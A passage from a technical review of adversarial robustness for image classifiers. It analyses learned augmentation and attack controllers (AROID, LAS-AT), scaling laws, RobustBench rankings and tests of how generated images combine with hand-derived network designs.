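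It is also unclear how much the controller contributes. The ablation that comes closest to testing this trains the controller only on the target task, without meta-training. On TinyImageNet, this lowers the AutoAttack score from 28.55% to 25.94% at 20 billion operations and from 29.64% to 27.13% at 40 billion. RobustResNet scores 25.84% and 27.45%, so without meta-training the controller's choices were about as good as RobustResNet's fixed rules. The equivalent CIFAR-10 results seem to contain a copying error, because the row for 10 billion operations repeats the clean accuracy and all four error margins from the row for 5 billion.

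In another ablation, removing the sensitivity estimate from the state lowers the score on TinyImageNet by 4.70 points at 20 billion operations. This is a larger drop than omitting meta-training causes, even though the estimate hardly varies once the teacher, dataset and attack are fixed. Wang and colleagues do not report results for networks compressed at random with the same options, including the RobustResNet block.

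### Choosing the augmentations

Adversarial AutoAugment takes the controller's reward from the classifier during its normal training, so the program does not have to train a new network for each policy. In each epoch, the controller proposes eight augmentation policies out of about 10²² possible ones. Each policy is a list of five pairs of operations with their strengths. The program applies all eight policies to every batch, and each policy's reward is the classifier's average loss on the images that policy altered. The program then normalises the rewards across the eight policies, which serves the same purpose as a baseline.

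The controller therefore learns to make training images difficult. Zhang and colleagues report that the method took about a twelfth of AutoAugment's computation on ImageNet. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it lowered a WRN-28-10's test error by 0.78 points compared with AutoAugment. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the controller and the classifier. The training images are altered by operations such as rotation and shearing, not by perturbations computed with PGD.

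Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, designed a controller specifically for adversarial training. Its policy network takes a single image as the state and has four outputs, which choose a flip, a crop, a change of colour or shape, and a patch to blank out. Each output assigns a probability to every available operation and strength, including no change. The program samples one option from each output, applies them in order, perturbs the result with PGD and trains the classifier on it. The choices can therefore differ between images and change as training progresses.

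The policy network has three objectives. Vulnerability is the extra loss that an attack causes on the augmented image x̂:

$$V=L\big(\rho(\hat x);\theta_{\text{tgt}}\big)-L\big(\hat x;\theta_{\text{tgt}}\big)$$

where ρ(x̂) is the attacked version and θ_tgt are the weights of the classifier in training. Affinity measures how much the augmentation distorts the image for a second classifier, θ_aft, which Li and colleagues trained beforehand without augmentation:

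$$F=L\big(\hat x;\theta_{\text{aft}}\big)-L\big(x;\theta_{\text{aft}}\big)$$

The reward, V − λF, is high for images that are easy to attack but still recognisable. The third objective, diversity, penalises very high or very low probabilities so that the policy keeps trying many operations.

For example, suppose that rotating an image gives V = 1.1 and F = 0.8, while brightening it gives V = 0.9 and F = 0.1. With λ = 0.3, the reward is 0.86 for rotating and 0.87 for brightening. The reward for brightening is slightly higher because the rotated image, though easier to attack, is much less like the original.

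The program trains the policy network using REINFORCE with a baseline, b. For each image, it samples several sets of augmentations (eight in the main ablations) and uses their average reward as b. It updates the policy once every few classifier updates. The diversity penalty can be differentiated directly, so it does not need REINFORCE.

This design greatly reduces the search time. In the journal version, *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024), the search for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 takes 9 hours, compared with 412 hours for IDBH and 5,000 for AutoAugment. The first two figures are for an A100 processor and the third is for an older P100, so the comparison with AutoAugment exaggerates the speedup. IDBH, an earlier method for adversarial training that applies one fixed policy to every image, was slow because it fully trained a network for each of 80 candidate policies, at about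 five hours each.

Comparison with IDBH is also the best available test of what the controller adds, since IDBH uses the same four kinds of augmentation with a fixed policy. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, as reported in the 2023 preprint. PreAct ResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The basic augmentation is flips and crops, except on SVHN, where there is none.

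| Dataset and network | Basic augmentation | IDBH | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.26% | 55.29% | 55.91% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | – | 50.47% | 50.57% |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.56% | 54.56% | 54.49% |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 66.47% | 69.93% | 71.32% |

A fixed policy thus provides most of the gain over basic augmentation. AROID leads clearly only in the first and last rows, where the researchers had tuned IDBH on a smaller network to save time. In the two PreAct ResNet-18 rows, they had tuned IDBH on the network under test, and the two methods perform almost equally. AROID's advantage may come mainly from being able to tune its policy on a large network in an acceptable amount of computing time, rather than from giving each image its own policy.

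TrivialAugment, which chooses operations and strengths at random, scored 53.86% on CIFAR-10 with the WRN-34-10, 2.05 points below AROID. The two methods use different sets of operations, so the gap does not measure the effect of learning alone. AutoAugment's policy, learned for clean accuracy, scored 54.60%, 2.34 points above flips and crops, although researchers up to 2021 had found no benefit from AutoAugment in adversarial training.

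In experiments with the PreAct ResNet-18, Li and colleagues also removed each objective in turn. Removing affinity lowered robust accuracy from 50.57% to 49.72%. Removing diversity lowered it to 22.47%, and results varied widely between runs, because the policy came to use only a few operations. Removing vulnerability, the only objective that involves an attack, lowered robust accuracy by just 0.16 points, about as much as results vary by chance. In this setting, a policy trained only to favour varied and fairly mild augmentations therefore did almost as well as one trained with all three objectives.

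Li and colleagues also reused the policy networks saved during one training run to train a second classifier of the same design. Robust accuracy was 55.61%, compared with 55.91% when the policy was trained alongside the classifier. Reusing a policy avoids most of the extra computation, though they did not try it with a different architecture.

The preprint's main experiments use no generated or external images. In the 2023 work on better diffusion models, none of five augmentations improved on flips and crops once the training set included generated images, so AROID's gain could also shrink if such images were added.

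### Choosing the attack

In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to choose the settings of the PGD attack, without otherwise changing the training images. The controller, called the strategy network, is a ResNet-18 that takes a training image and chooses the perturbation budget (3/255 to 15/255), the step size (1/255 to 6/255) and the number of steps (3 to 15). If the budget and step size are whole multiples of 1/255, there are 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 possible attacks for each image.

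The simplest reward would be the classifier's loss on the attacked image, L₁, but this does not show whether training on the image does any good. The program therefore makes a trial update of the classifier with the attacked image and tests the result. The reward is

$$r=L_1-2\,L_{\text{PGD}}-4\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where L_PGD is the updated classifier's loss under a standard ten-step attack and L_clean is its loss on the clean image. Suppose a strong attack gives losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, in the order of the formula, and a weak one gives 1.5, 1.25 and 0.3. The rewards are −2.0 and −2.2, so the strong attack is better.

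Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE without a baseline. In this example both rewards are negative, so trying either attack lowers its probability, and the controller learns only from the difference between the two reductions. It can still learn the right preference over many images, but a baseline would probably make learning steadier.

The table compares a fixed attack with the learned one for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. All scores were measured under AutoAttack.

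| Training method | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, learned | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping | 51.69% | 53.58% | 27.86% | 29.03% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 25.94% | 28.12% |
| AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% | 28.86% | 30.77% |

The learned attack is better in every case, by 0.75 to 2.18 points. It also raises clean accuracy in five of the six comparisons, all except TRADES on CIFAR-10. The version with AWP scored 57.61% with a WRN-70-16, only 0.41 points above the best earlier result for that architecture without extra data.

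The controller adds some computation. Training a ResNet-18 took 365 minutes instead of 261 when the program updated the strategy network once for every 40 classifier updates. (The paper describes this ratio the other way round, but only this reading fits the training times.) Jia and colleagues chose 40 because it gave the highest robust accuracy of five settings, 54.29% under ten-step PGD. The five settings averaged 53.85% and the fixed attack scored 53.15%, so the average gain was about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the best setting.

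The LAS-AT paper also compares its method with hand-designed schedules that move from weak attacks to stronger ones. Under 20-step PGD, LAS-AT scored 55.61% and the best schedule, friendly adversarial training, scored 49.86%. But training with a fixed attack scored only 45.8% in this comparison, while fixed PGD training with early stopping scored 55.08% in the paper's main experiments. Much of LAS-AT's apparent advantage over the schedules may therefore come from training details such as early stopping.

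The comparison with random search is less informative than it could be. Jia and colleagues tested random search, Adversarial AutoAugment's method and another automatic search over the same range of attack settings. They report that LAS-AT was the most robust under every attack, but give the results only as a bar chart. Random search usually means trying several settings and keeping the best. A stricter control would be to draw a new random attack for every image, which would match the variety of LAS-AT's attacks without learning.

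An ablation of the reward, again with a ResNet-18, suggests that the trial update helps a little. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06% with L₁ alone and 49.89% with all three terms. The strategy network used the full range of budgets at first and later concentrated on a few large ones. Training at a fixed budget above 8/255, or raising the budget on a simple schedule, might produce part of the same gain.

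Li and colleagues list LAS-AT's published scores beside their own for the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, AROID with standard adversarial training reaches 55.91% and LAS-AT reaches 53.58%. Adding AWP raises these scores to 56.98% and 55.52%. Choosing augmentations therefore appears to help more than choosing attacks, although IDBH's fixed policy, at 55.29% without AWP, also beats LAS-AT without AWP.

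## Scaling studies and the public leaderboard

Most of the experiments described so far changed one choice on one or two networks. In a scaling study, researchers train hundreds of networks and fit a curve to the results. For CIFAR-10, the most detailed curve predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly with more computation and level off near 90%. The same study produced the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard. All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries rely on generated images, and none of the 99 entries lists an architecture from an automatic search.

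### A law for size, images and image quality

For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators at various settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They used the training method of Wang and colleagues (2023), but left out the original photographs and used almost every image only once, so that each extra image was new to the network.

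With their fitted constants filled in, the main law is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

where L is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the images increase. The third remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it. The negative exponent in the second term means that adding images helps less when the images are poor.

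A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under PGD with 40 steps:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Their best network, a WRN-94-16, is a good test of the scaling law because it is larger than any network used to fit it. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.75, drawn from 300 million different ones. The law's three terms are 0.0589, 0.0744 and 0.5643. They sum to 0.6976, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 73.5%.

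The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. AutoAttack scores are usually about a point lower than scores under this PGD attack, so the network did roughly a point better than predicted. The training set included one original photograph for every seven generated images, which may have helped. Rounding in the published constants could also shift the prediction by about a point.

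The third term makes up four fifths of the predicted loss, so further scaling gains little. Doubling both the network and the number of images would take four times the computation and add about 1.5 points. Perfect images, with an FID of 0, would add about 4.5 points at the same size.

The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.59%, 0.9 points more than the WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, so the original photographs affected it only through the generators.

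### The predicted ceiling

With perfect images and no limit on N or D, the loss falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%. With images of the present quality, the ceiling is about 83%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

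These are very long extrapolations, and the choice of formula affects them. A second formula, which fits the poorest images better, puts the ceiling at about 87%, and a third, a simple power law, has no ceiling. At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation of the best network, the three formulas predict losses of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.50 for images with an FID of 1.76. By the conversion above, these losses correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 79% and 88%. The training runs alone therefore do not establish that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

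A small labelling test with people gives separate evidence for a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, 632 of which it also misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the clean ones.

The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

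Some of the attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show, making one horse, for example, look like a different animal. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

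The close match between 89.8% and 90.46% may be partly a coincidence. The attacks targeted one network, and attacking another would have produced different altered images. The human labellers also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of the shortfall comes from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels. Three labellers from the research team are too few for a precise estimate.

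The test shows that a change of 8/255 can alter the apparent class of a small image, which undermines the usual assumption that the original label stays correct. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks were also more likely to fool people. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require a classifier to give some images labels that people no longer consider right.

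### Two other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, loss function, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, and trained with or without the million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had released. They then took the best network at each level of computation and fitted

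$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise a score of 60% to 61.4%. The electricity needed rises almost in proportion to the computation. The later law predicts only a slightly larger gain. Starting from the WRN-94-16, ten times the computation, split evenly between network and images, would add 2.4 points.

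Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The most useful settings were whether the training set included generated images, the loss function and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference when the training set had no generated images. Adding generated images reduced the effect of both and increased the effect of network size. Results from training on the original photographs alone may therefore change once generated images are added.

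The study has no repeated runs, and its networks scored lower than expected. A WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images reached 59.92%, while Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings but didn't find the reason, and they suggest that the original method is sensitive to small changes. Training length may also contribute, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, half as many as Rebuffi and colleagues used to reach the same 63.58%. The 3.66-point gap is larger than many of the gains that other researchers attribute to a new architecture or controller.

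In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of robustness, against attacks that used no information about the network and had no perturbation budget. These attacks included geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, noise, blur and artistic versions of the same subject. The team tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most were large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

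The measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. It fell with the number of training images x:

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}x$$

The formula gives an attack success rate of 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. Ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 for ten times as many images. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), so neither figure shows the effect of size or data alone. The type of data mattered too. DINOv2, which trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

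These results do not carry over to gradient-based attacks limited to small perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues point out that CLIP is vulnerable to such attacks, although it performs well on many kinds of new images.

### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 entries for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, none from after 2024. The table shows selected entries, including the best trained without generated images and the best trained without extra images of any kind. RobustBench does not list parameter counts, so those in the table come from the papers or are calculated from the layer sizes.

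| Dataset and place | Architecture | Parameters | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 366 million | 300 million generated | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3rd | WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million generated | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 4th | RaWRN-70-16 | – | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
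| CIFAR-10, 5th | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 11th | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 500,000 real | 66.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 38th | WRN-34-20 | 184 million | None | 58.09% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 2nd | WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 267 million | 50 million generated | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 4th | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 50 million generated | 39.18% |
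| CIFAR-100, 7th | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Real photographs | 36.88% |
| CIFAR-100, 13th | WRN-34-10 | 46 million | None | 32.52% |

Developers add the MeanSparse operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. It raised the WRN-94-16's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same thing happened with the other two MeanSparse entries on these lists.

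On RobustBench, 26 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries and 13 of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries use generated images. These include all of the top ten entries on CIFAR-10 and seven of the top ten on CIFAR-100.

No entry on either list names an automatically searched architecture. The closest are designs that researchers derived from systematic experiments, such as the RaWRN-70-16 by Peng and colleagues and the WideResNet-A4 from *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, which ranks 14th on CIFAR-10 with 65.79%. A few entries use controllers. LAS-AT, which uses one, ranks 43rd and 55th on CIFAR-10 and 17th and 23rd on CIFAR-100.

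On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the leaderboard's highest score in June 2024 was 59.56%. MeanSparse raised it to 59.64%, a small gain that may also disappear under a stronger attack. Some of the strongest ImageNet networks use newer designs than wide residual networks. Singh, Croce and Hein obtained leading results in 2023 by applying one training scheme to ConvNeXts and vision transformers. They also found that using convolutions at the input, instead of cutting the image directly into patches, improved robustness to kinds of attack not used in training.

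### What the ranking cannot separate

The first and fifth CIFAR-10 entries are 3.02 points apart. The first network is larger and deeper, its images came from three generators instead of one, and it trained on 500 million images instead of 100 million, counting repeats. The ranking alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. The scaling law predicts a difference of 3.0 points, of which about 2.4 come from the longer training on more images, a third of a point from the larger network and 0.2 from better images. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the law, which covers only one family of networks and one training method.

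Entries from the same paper are easier to compare because they usually share a training method. On CIFAR-100, one team's WRN-34-10 scored 32.52% with AutoAugment, whose augmentation policy came from a controller, and 31.91% without it. On CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 and a deeper WRN-106-16 with a million generated images each, and the deeper model scored 0.38 points higher. Even in these pairs, each entry is a single training run.

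The ranking is even less useful for judging techniques that few or no entries use. LAS-AT's best network scores 13 points lower than the fifth-placed entry, which has the same architecture, but the LAS-AT network was trained without generated images. RobustBench has no entry that combines LAS-AT with generated images.

The leaderboard has no searched architectures because nobody has submitted one. The searched networks are also small. ARNAS scored 52.66% with 4.5 million parameters and basic adversarial training, which would put it about 70th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Every network in the top ten has at least eight times as many parameters and was trained on at least 20 million generated images. ARNAS's rank would therefore mostly reflect its size and training, and it gives little indication of how a large searched network would do if trained on the same images.

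## Experiments that combine techniques

Few researchers have tested the techniques both separately and together, which is necessary to determine how much each contributes to a leaderboard score. The most informative experiments combine generated images with networks designed by hand. In all seven comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a redesigned network trained on generated images beat an ordinary network trained on the same number of images, by 0.38 to 3.45 points. No known experiment tests generated images, an automatic architecture search and a controller both separately and together.

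### The four-run test

For two techniques, A and B, researchers need four results under the same attack: R₀ with neither technique, R_A and R_B with one each, and R_AB with both. The interaction is

$$I=R_{AB}-R_A-R_B+R_0$$

If the interaction is zero, the combined gain is the sum of the two separate gains. A positive interaction means the techniques strengthen each other, and a negative one means they overlap.

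Suppose a network scores 50% with neither technique, 56% with generated images, 52% with a better design and 57% with both. The interaction is 57 − 56 − 52 + 50, or −1 point, so the better design adds half as much when generated images are also used. The combination still beats generated images alone by one point, which is what matters to a developer deciding whether to use both.

The four networks should have about the same number of parameters, train for the same number of steps and be tuned with equal care. If poor training lowers the baseline's score by two points, each technique's measured gain will be two points too high and the interaction two points too low.

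Estimates of interactions are also noisier than estimates of simple gains. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of s, an interaction estimated from one run of each of the four combinations has a standard deviation of 2s. If s is 0.4 points, that is 0.8 points, so an interaction of one point could easily be chance. Three runs of each combination, twelve in all, would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.46 points.

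An interaction measured in percentage points can be negative even when neither technique interferes with the other. Suppose one technique always removes a fifth of a network's errors under attack and another always removes a tenth. If the network's accuracy under attack starts at 50%, the first technique alone raises it to 60%, the second alone to 55%, and both together to 64%. The combined gain of 14 points is one less than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction is −1 point.

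Testing three techniques, A, B and C, takes eight runs, one for each combination. The runs give an interaction for each pair and a three-way interaction, which is the interaction of A and B with C present minus their interaction with C absent. The three-way interaction has a standard deviation about 2.8 times that of a single run.

Several experiments on augmentation, attack settings and diffusion features happen to include all four runs needed to calculate an interaction. Generated images and CutMix have an interaction of −2.28 points on the WRN-70-16, so their gains clearly overlap. The learned attacks of Jia and colleagues and adversarial weight perturbation have interactions of −0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and +0.74 on CIFAR-100, which are consistent with their gains adding. On ImageNet, the gains from the diffusion features of Huang and colleagues (2026) and from generated images nearly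 add, with interactions of −0.29 points for ConvNeXt-B and −0.68 for ViT-B/16.

### Designs worked out by hand

The clearest tests of architecture combined with generated data use designs that researchers derived from experiments rather than from a search algorithm. The researchers train many variants, look for patterns in the results and turn those patterns into design rules.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues report that among wide residual networks with the same number of parameters, one configuration may be more robust than the others. Their design rule includes making the last stage shallower or narrower, which lowers the rate at which the network's output can change with its input. The rule also improved VGG networks, DenseNets and networks found by DARTS, an automatic search method. A hand-derived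 rule can therefore improve on the results of an automatic search, at least when the search optimized only for ordinary accuracy.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, by Shihua Huang and colleagues, gives a more detailed recipe that combines a new residual block, RobustResBlock, with RobustScaling, a rule for depth and width. RC-NAS later used the resulting RobustResNets for comparison. The team repeated its runs to check the findings, which it describes as empirical, but offers no theory to explain them.

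The team's RobustBench entry, WideResNet-A4, combines the new architecture with extra images. It has no matching runs without the new architecture or without the extra images, so its score can't be used to determine how the two interact.

In the RobustResNet experiments, the effect of the activation function depended on a training setting. Most networks use ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input and has a kink at zero. SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)), has a similar shape without the kink. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions such as SiLU improved on ReLU only when they excluded the scaling parameters of the normalisation layers from weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero.

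### Design rules from random samples

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, tried to settle such disagreements by working on ImageNet first and then testing their rules on smaller datasets. Their rule for depth and width uses the ratio

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\cdots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of stages, W_i is the number of channels in stage i and D_i is its number of residual blocks. The formula omits the last stage because earlier work had found that reducing its capacity improves robustness.

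They found the best range for this ratio by random sampling.

1. They drew networks at random with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks and up to 1,000 channels per stage, and aimed for about 26 million parameters.
2. They trained each network on ImageNet with Fast-AT, a quick form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks.
3. They measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.
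4. They took the best 10% of networks at each budget and kept the range of ratios that these groups had in common.

The target range for the ratio of channels to blocks, averaged over the first three stages, was 7.5 to 13.5. ResNet-50 is far above it at 32. Its first three stages have 3, 4 and 6 blocks and 64, 128 and 256 channels, which gives ratios of 21.3, 32 and 42.7. The redesigned version has 5, 8 and 13 blocks and 36, 72 and 140 channels, for an average of about 9. It is deeper and narrower but has almost the same number of parameters. Lowering the ratio further does not help, because training became unstable when it was close to zero.

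Random sampling is better than a search for learning how robustness changes with the ratio, because the sample includes poor designs as well as good ones. However, Peng and colleagues seem to have chosen and checked the range on the same sampled networks, so their later tests on other networks are better evidence.

The remaining rules concern the network's first layers, its blocks and its activation function. The first layers, called the stem, shrink the image before the main stages. Cutting the image into separate patches, as vision transformers do, was less robust than using overlapping convolutions that shrink the image more gradually. The rule for blocks adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each channel over the whole image and use the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. The rule for the activation function replaces ReLU with SiLU.

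The table shows how a ResNet-50 scored as Peng and colleagues applied the rules one after another. The scores are for ten-step PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet, after Fast-AT. The last column gives the gain from each change when applied alone.

| Change | Score after this step | Gain at this step | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.59% | – | – |
| Depth and width | 33.87% | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Stem | 34.90% | 1.03 | 2.49 (later shrinking), 1.47 (more channels) |
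| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| SiLU | 39.65% | 3.22 | 3.48 |

The gains from making each change separately sum to 12.77 points, but making all the changes together gained 9.06. Most of the shortfall comes from the two changes to the stem, which gained 2.49 and 1.47 points separately but together added only 1.03 points to a network that already had the new depths and widths. Peng and colleagues trained each configuration in the table three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.31 points at this budget, so noise alone does not explain the shortfall.

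The result for squeeze-and-excitation contradicts an earlier finding that a plain version of the block hurts robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suspected the reduction ratio, r, which sets how narrow the block's middle layer is. Earlier researchers had tested only r = 16. In a new test on a WRN-22-10, small ratios were better. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.13% with r = 4 and 47.44% with r = 64, compared with 48.38% without the block. But r = 16 also gave a small gain, of 0.51 points, so the ratio cannot fully explain why the earlier test found that the block hurt robustness.

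With full PGD training on ImageNet, the rules raised AutoAttack scores at 4/255 by 6.5 to 9.2 points. ResNet-50's score rose from 34.96% to 44.14%, and WRN-101-2's rose from 42.00% to 48.94% while its parameter count fell from 127 million to 104 million. These are large gains for a design change, but none of these networks was trained on generated images, so ImageNet provides only two of the four runs in the test.

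The next table adds a comparison with the 2021 rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All three networks have 67 or 68 million parameters and use standard PGD training. "Ra" marks a network that follows the rules of Peng and colleagues, and WRN-34-R follows the 2021 rule. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
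|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 85.92% | 49.35% | 59.08% | 23.69% |
| WRN-34-R | 87.85% | 50.03% | 61.33% | 25.20% |
| Ra WRN-34-12 | 86.50% | 51.78% | 59.46% | 25.18% |

The newer rules give 1.75 points higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the two redesigned networks are equally robust, and the older rule gives higher clean accuracy.

### Hand-derived designs with generated images

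Peng and colleagues also trained ordinary and redesigned networks with the 2023 method of Wang, Pang and colleagues. They trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512, using a million images from EDM. This setup produced the gain they highlight for the WRN-70-16, from 65.02% to 66.33%.

The table combines these results with those from standard PGD training. All scores are for AutoAttack at 8/255, and the last column applies the four-run formula.

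| Dataset and network | Neither | New design | Generated images | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 48.45% | 51.96% | 61.66% | 65.11% | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-12 | 49.35% | 51.78% | 62.83% | 65.71% | +0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 50.19% | 52.13% | 65.02% | 66.33% | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 23.64% | 25.14% | 34.26% | 37.24% | +1.48 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-12 | 23.69% | 25.18% | 35.67% | 37.73% | +0.57 |
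| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 23.99% | 25.17% | 37.77% | 38.73% | −0.22 |

Three interactions are positive and three are negative, and they average about +0.3. Taken at face value, the gains from the architecture and the generated images are roughly additive.

However, the columns with generated images also differ from the others in loss function, because the method of Wang, Pang and colleagues replaces cross-entropy with TRADES. This method raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks by 13 to 15 points. When they held the rest of the method fixed, a million images added only 9.0 points to a WRN-28-10. Several points of the apparent data gain therefore probably come from the training method.

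The measured interaction depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Peng and colleagues also trained the WRN-28-10 with TRADES and no generated images, and the new design raised its score only from 51.79% to 52.10%. Using these two results instead of those from standard training changes the interaction on CIFAR-10 from −0.06 to +3.14. TRADES is closer to the recipe with generated images, which suggests that the design and the images strengthen each other.

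The result for generated images alone is also doubtful. Wang, Pang and colleagues had reported 63.35% for a WRN-28-10 with a million images and 400 epochs, while Peng and colleagues measured 61.66%. Using the higher score reduces the design's gain from 3.45 points to 1.76 and makes the interaction −1.75 with the standard baseline and +1.45 with the TRADES baseline. The sign of the interaction is therefore uncertain from the published results, but the combination beats generated images alone with either score.

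The gain from redesigning the network is smaller with more generated images. With 50 million, the ordinary WRN-70-16 scores 70.69% on RobustBench and the redesigned one scores 71.07%, a gain of 0.38 points, compared with 1.31 points with one million. The redesigned network leads by 1.39 points under 20-step PGD, but most of that lead disappears under RobustBench's stronger test. The recipe for 50 million images also trains for longer, and each score comes from one network, so these results don't show whether the extra images, the longer training or chance reduced the gain.

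The gain also tends to shrink as the network grows, possibly because the largest network's width-to-depth ratio is already closer to the recommended range, leaving less to gain from a new shape. The ratio is 60 for an ordinary WRN-28-10, 57.6 for a WRN-34-12 and 34.9 for a WRN-70-16.

The same calculation gives a ratio of 25.6 for the WRN-94-16 that leads RobustBench, about twice the top of the range. The third-place WRN-82-8 has a ratio of 14.8, only slightly above the range. Its lead over the larger WRN-70-16 is consistent with the rule, but it also trained on more images, so comparing the two networks does not isolate the effect of shape. Training a WRN-94-16 redesigned to follow the rule would be informative.

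Peng and colleagues say that their redesigned networks are more robust than the searched ones in their table. However, the table compares redesigned networks trained on generated images, which score 65% to 66% on CIFAR-10, with RobNet-large-v2 and AdvRush trained on the original photographs. A fairer comparison trains all the networks with TRADES and no generated images. AdvRush, enlarged to 33 million parameters, then scores 52.08%, the redesigned WRN-28-10, with 37 million, scores 52.10%, and RobNet-large-v2 scores 47.48%. Without generated images, the best searched design is therefore about as robust as the hand-derived one, and no published result shows how much generated images would improve it.

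### Several augmentations at once

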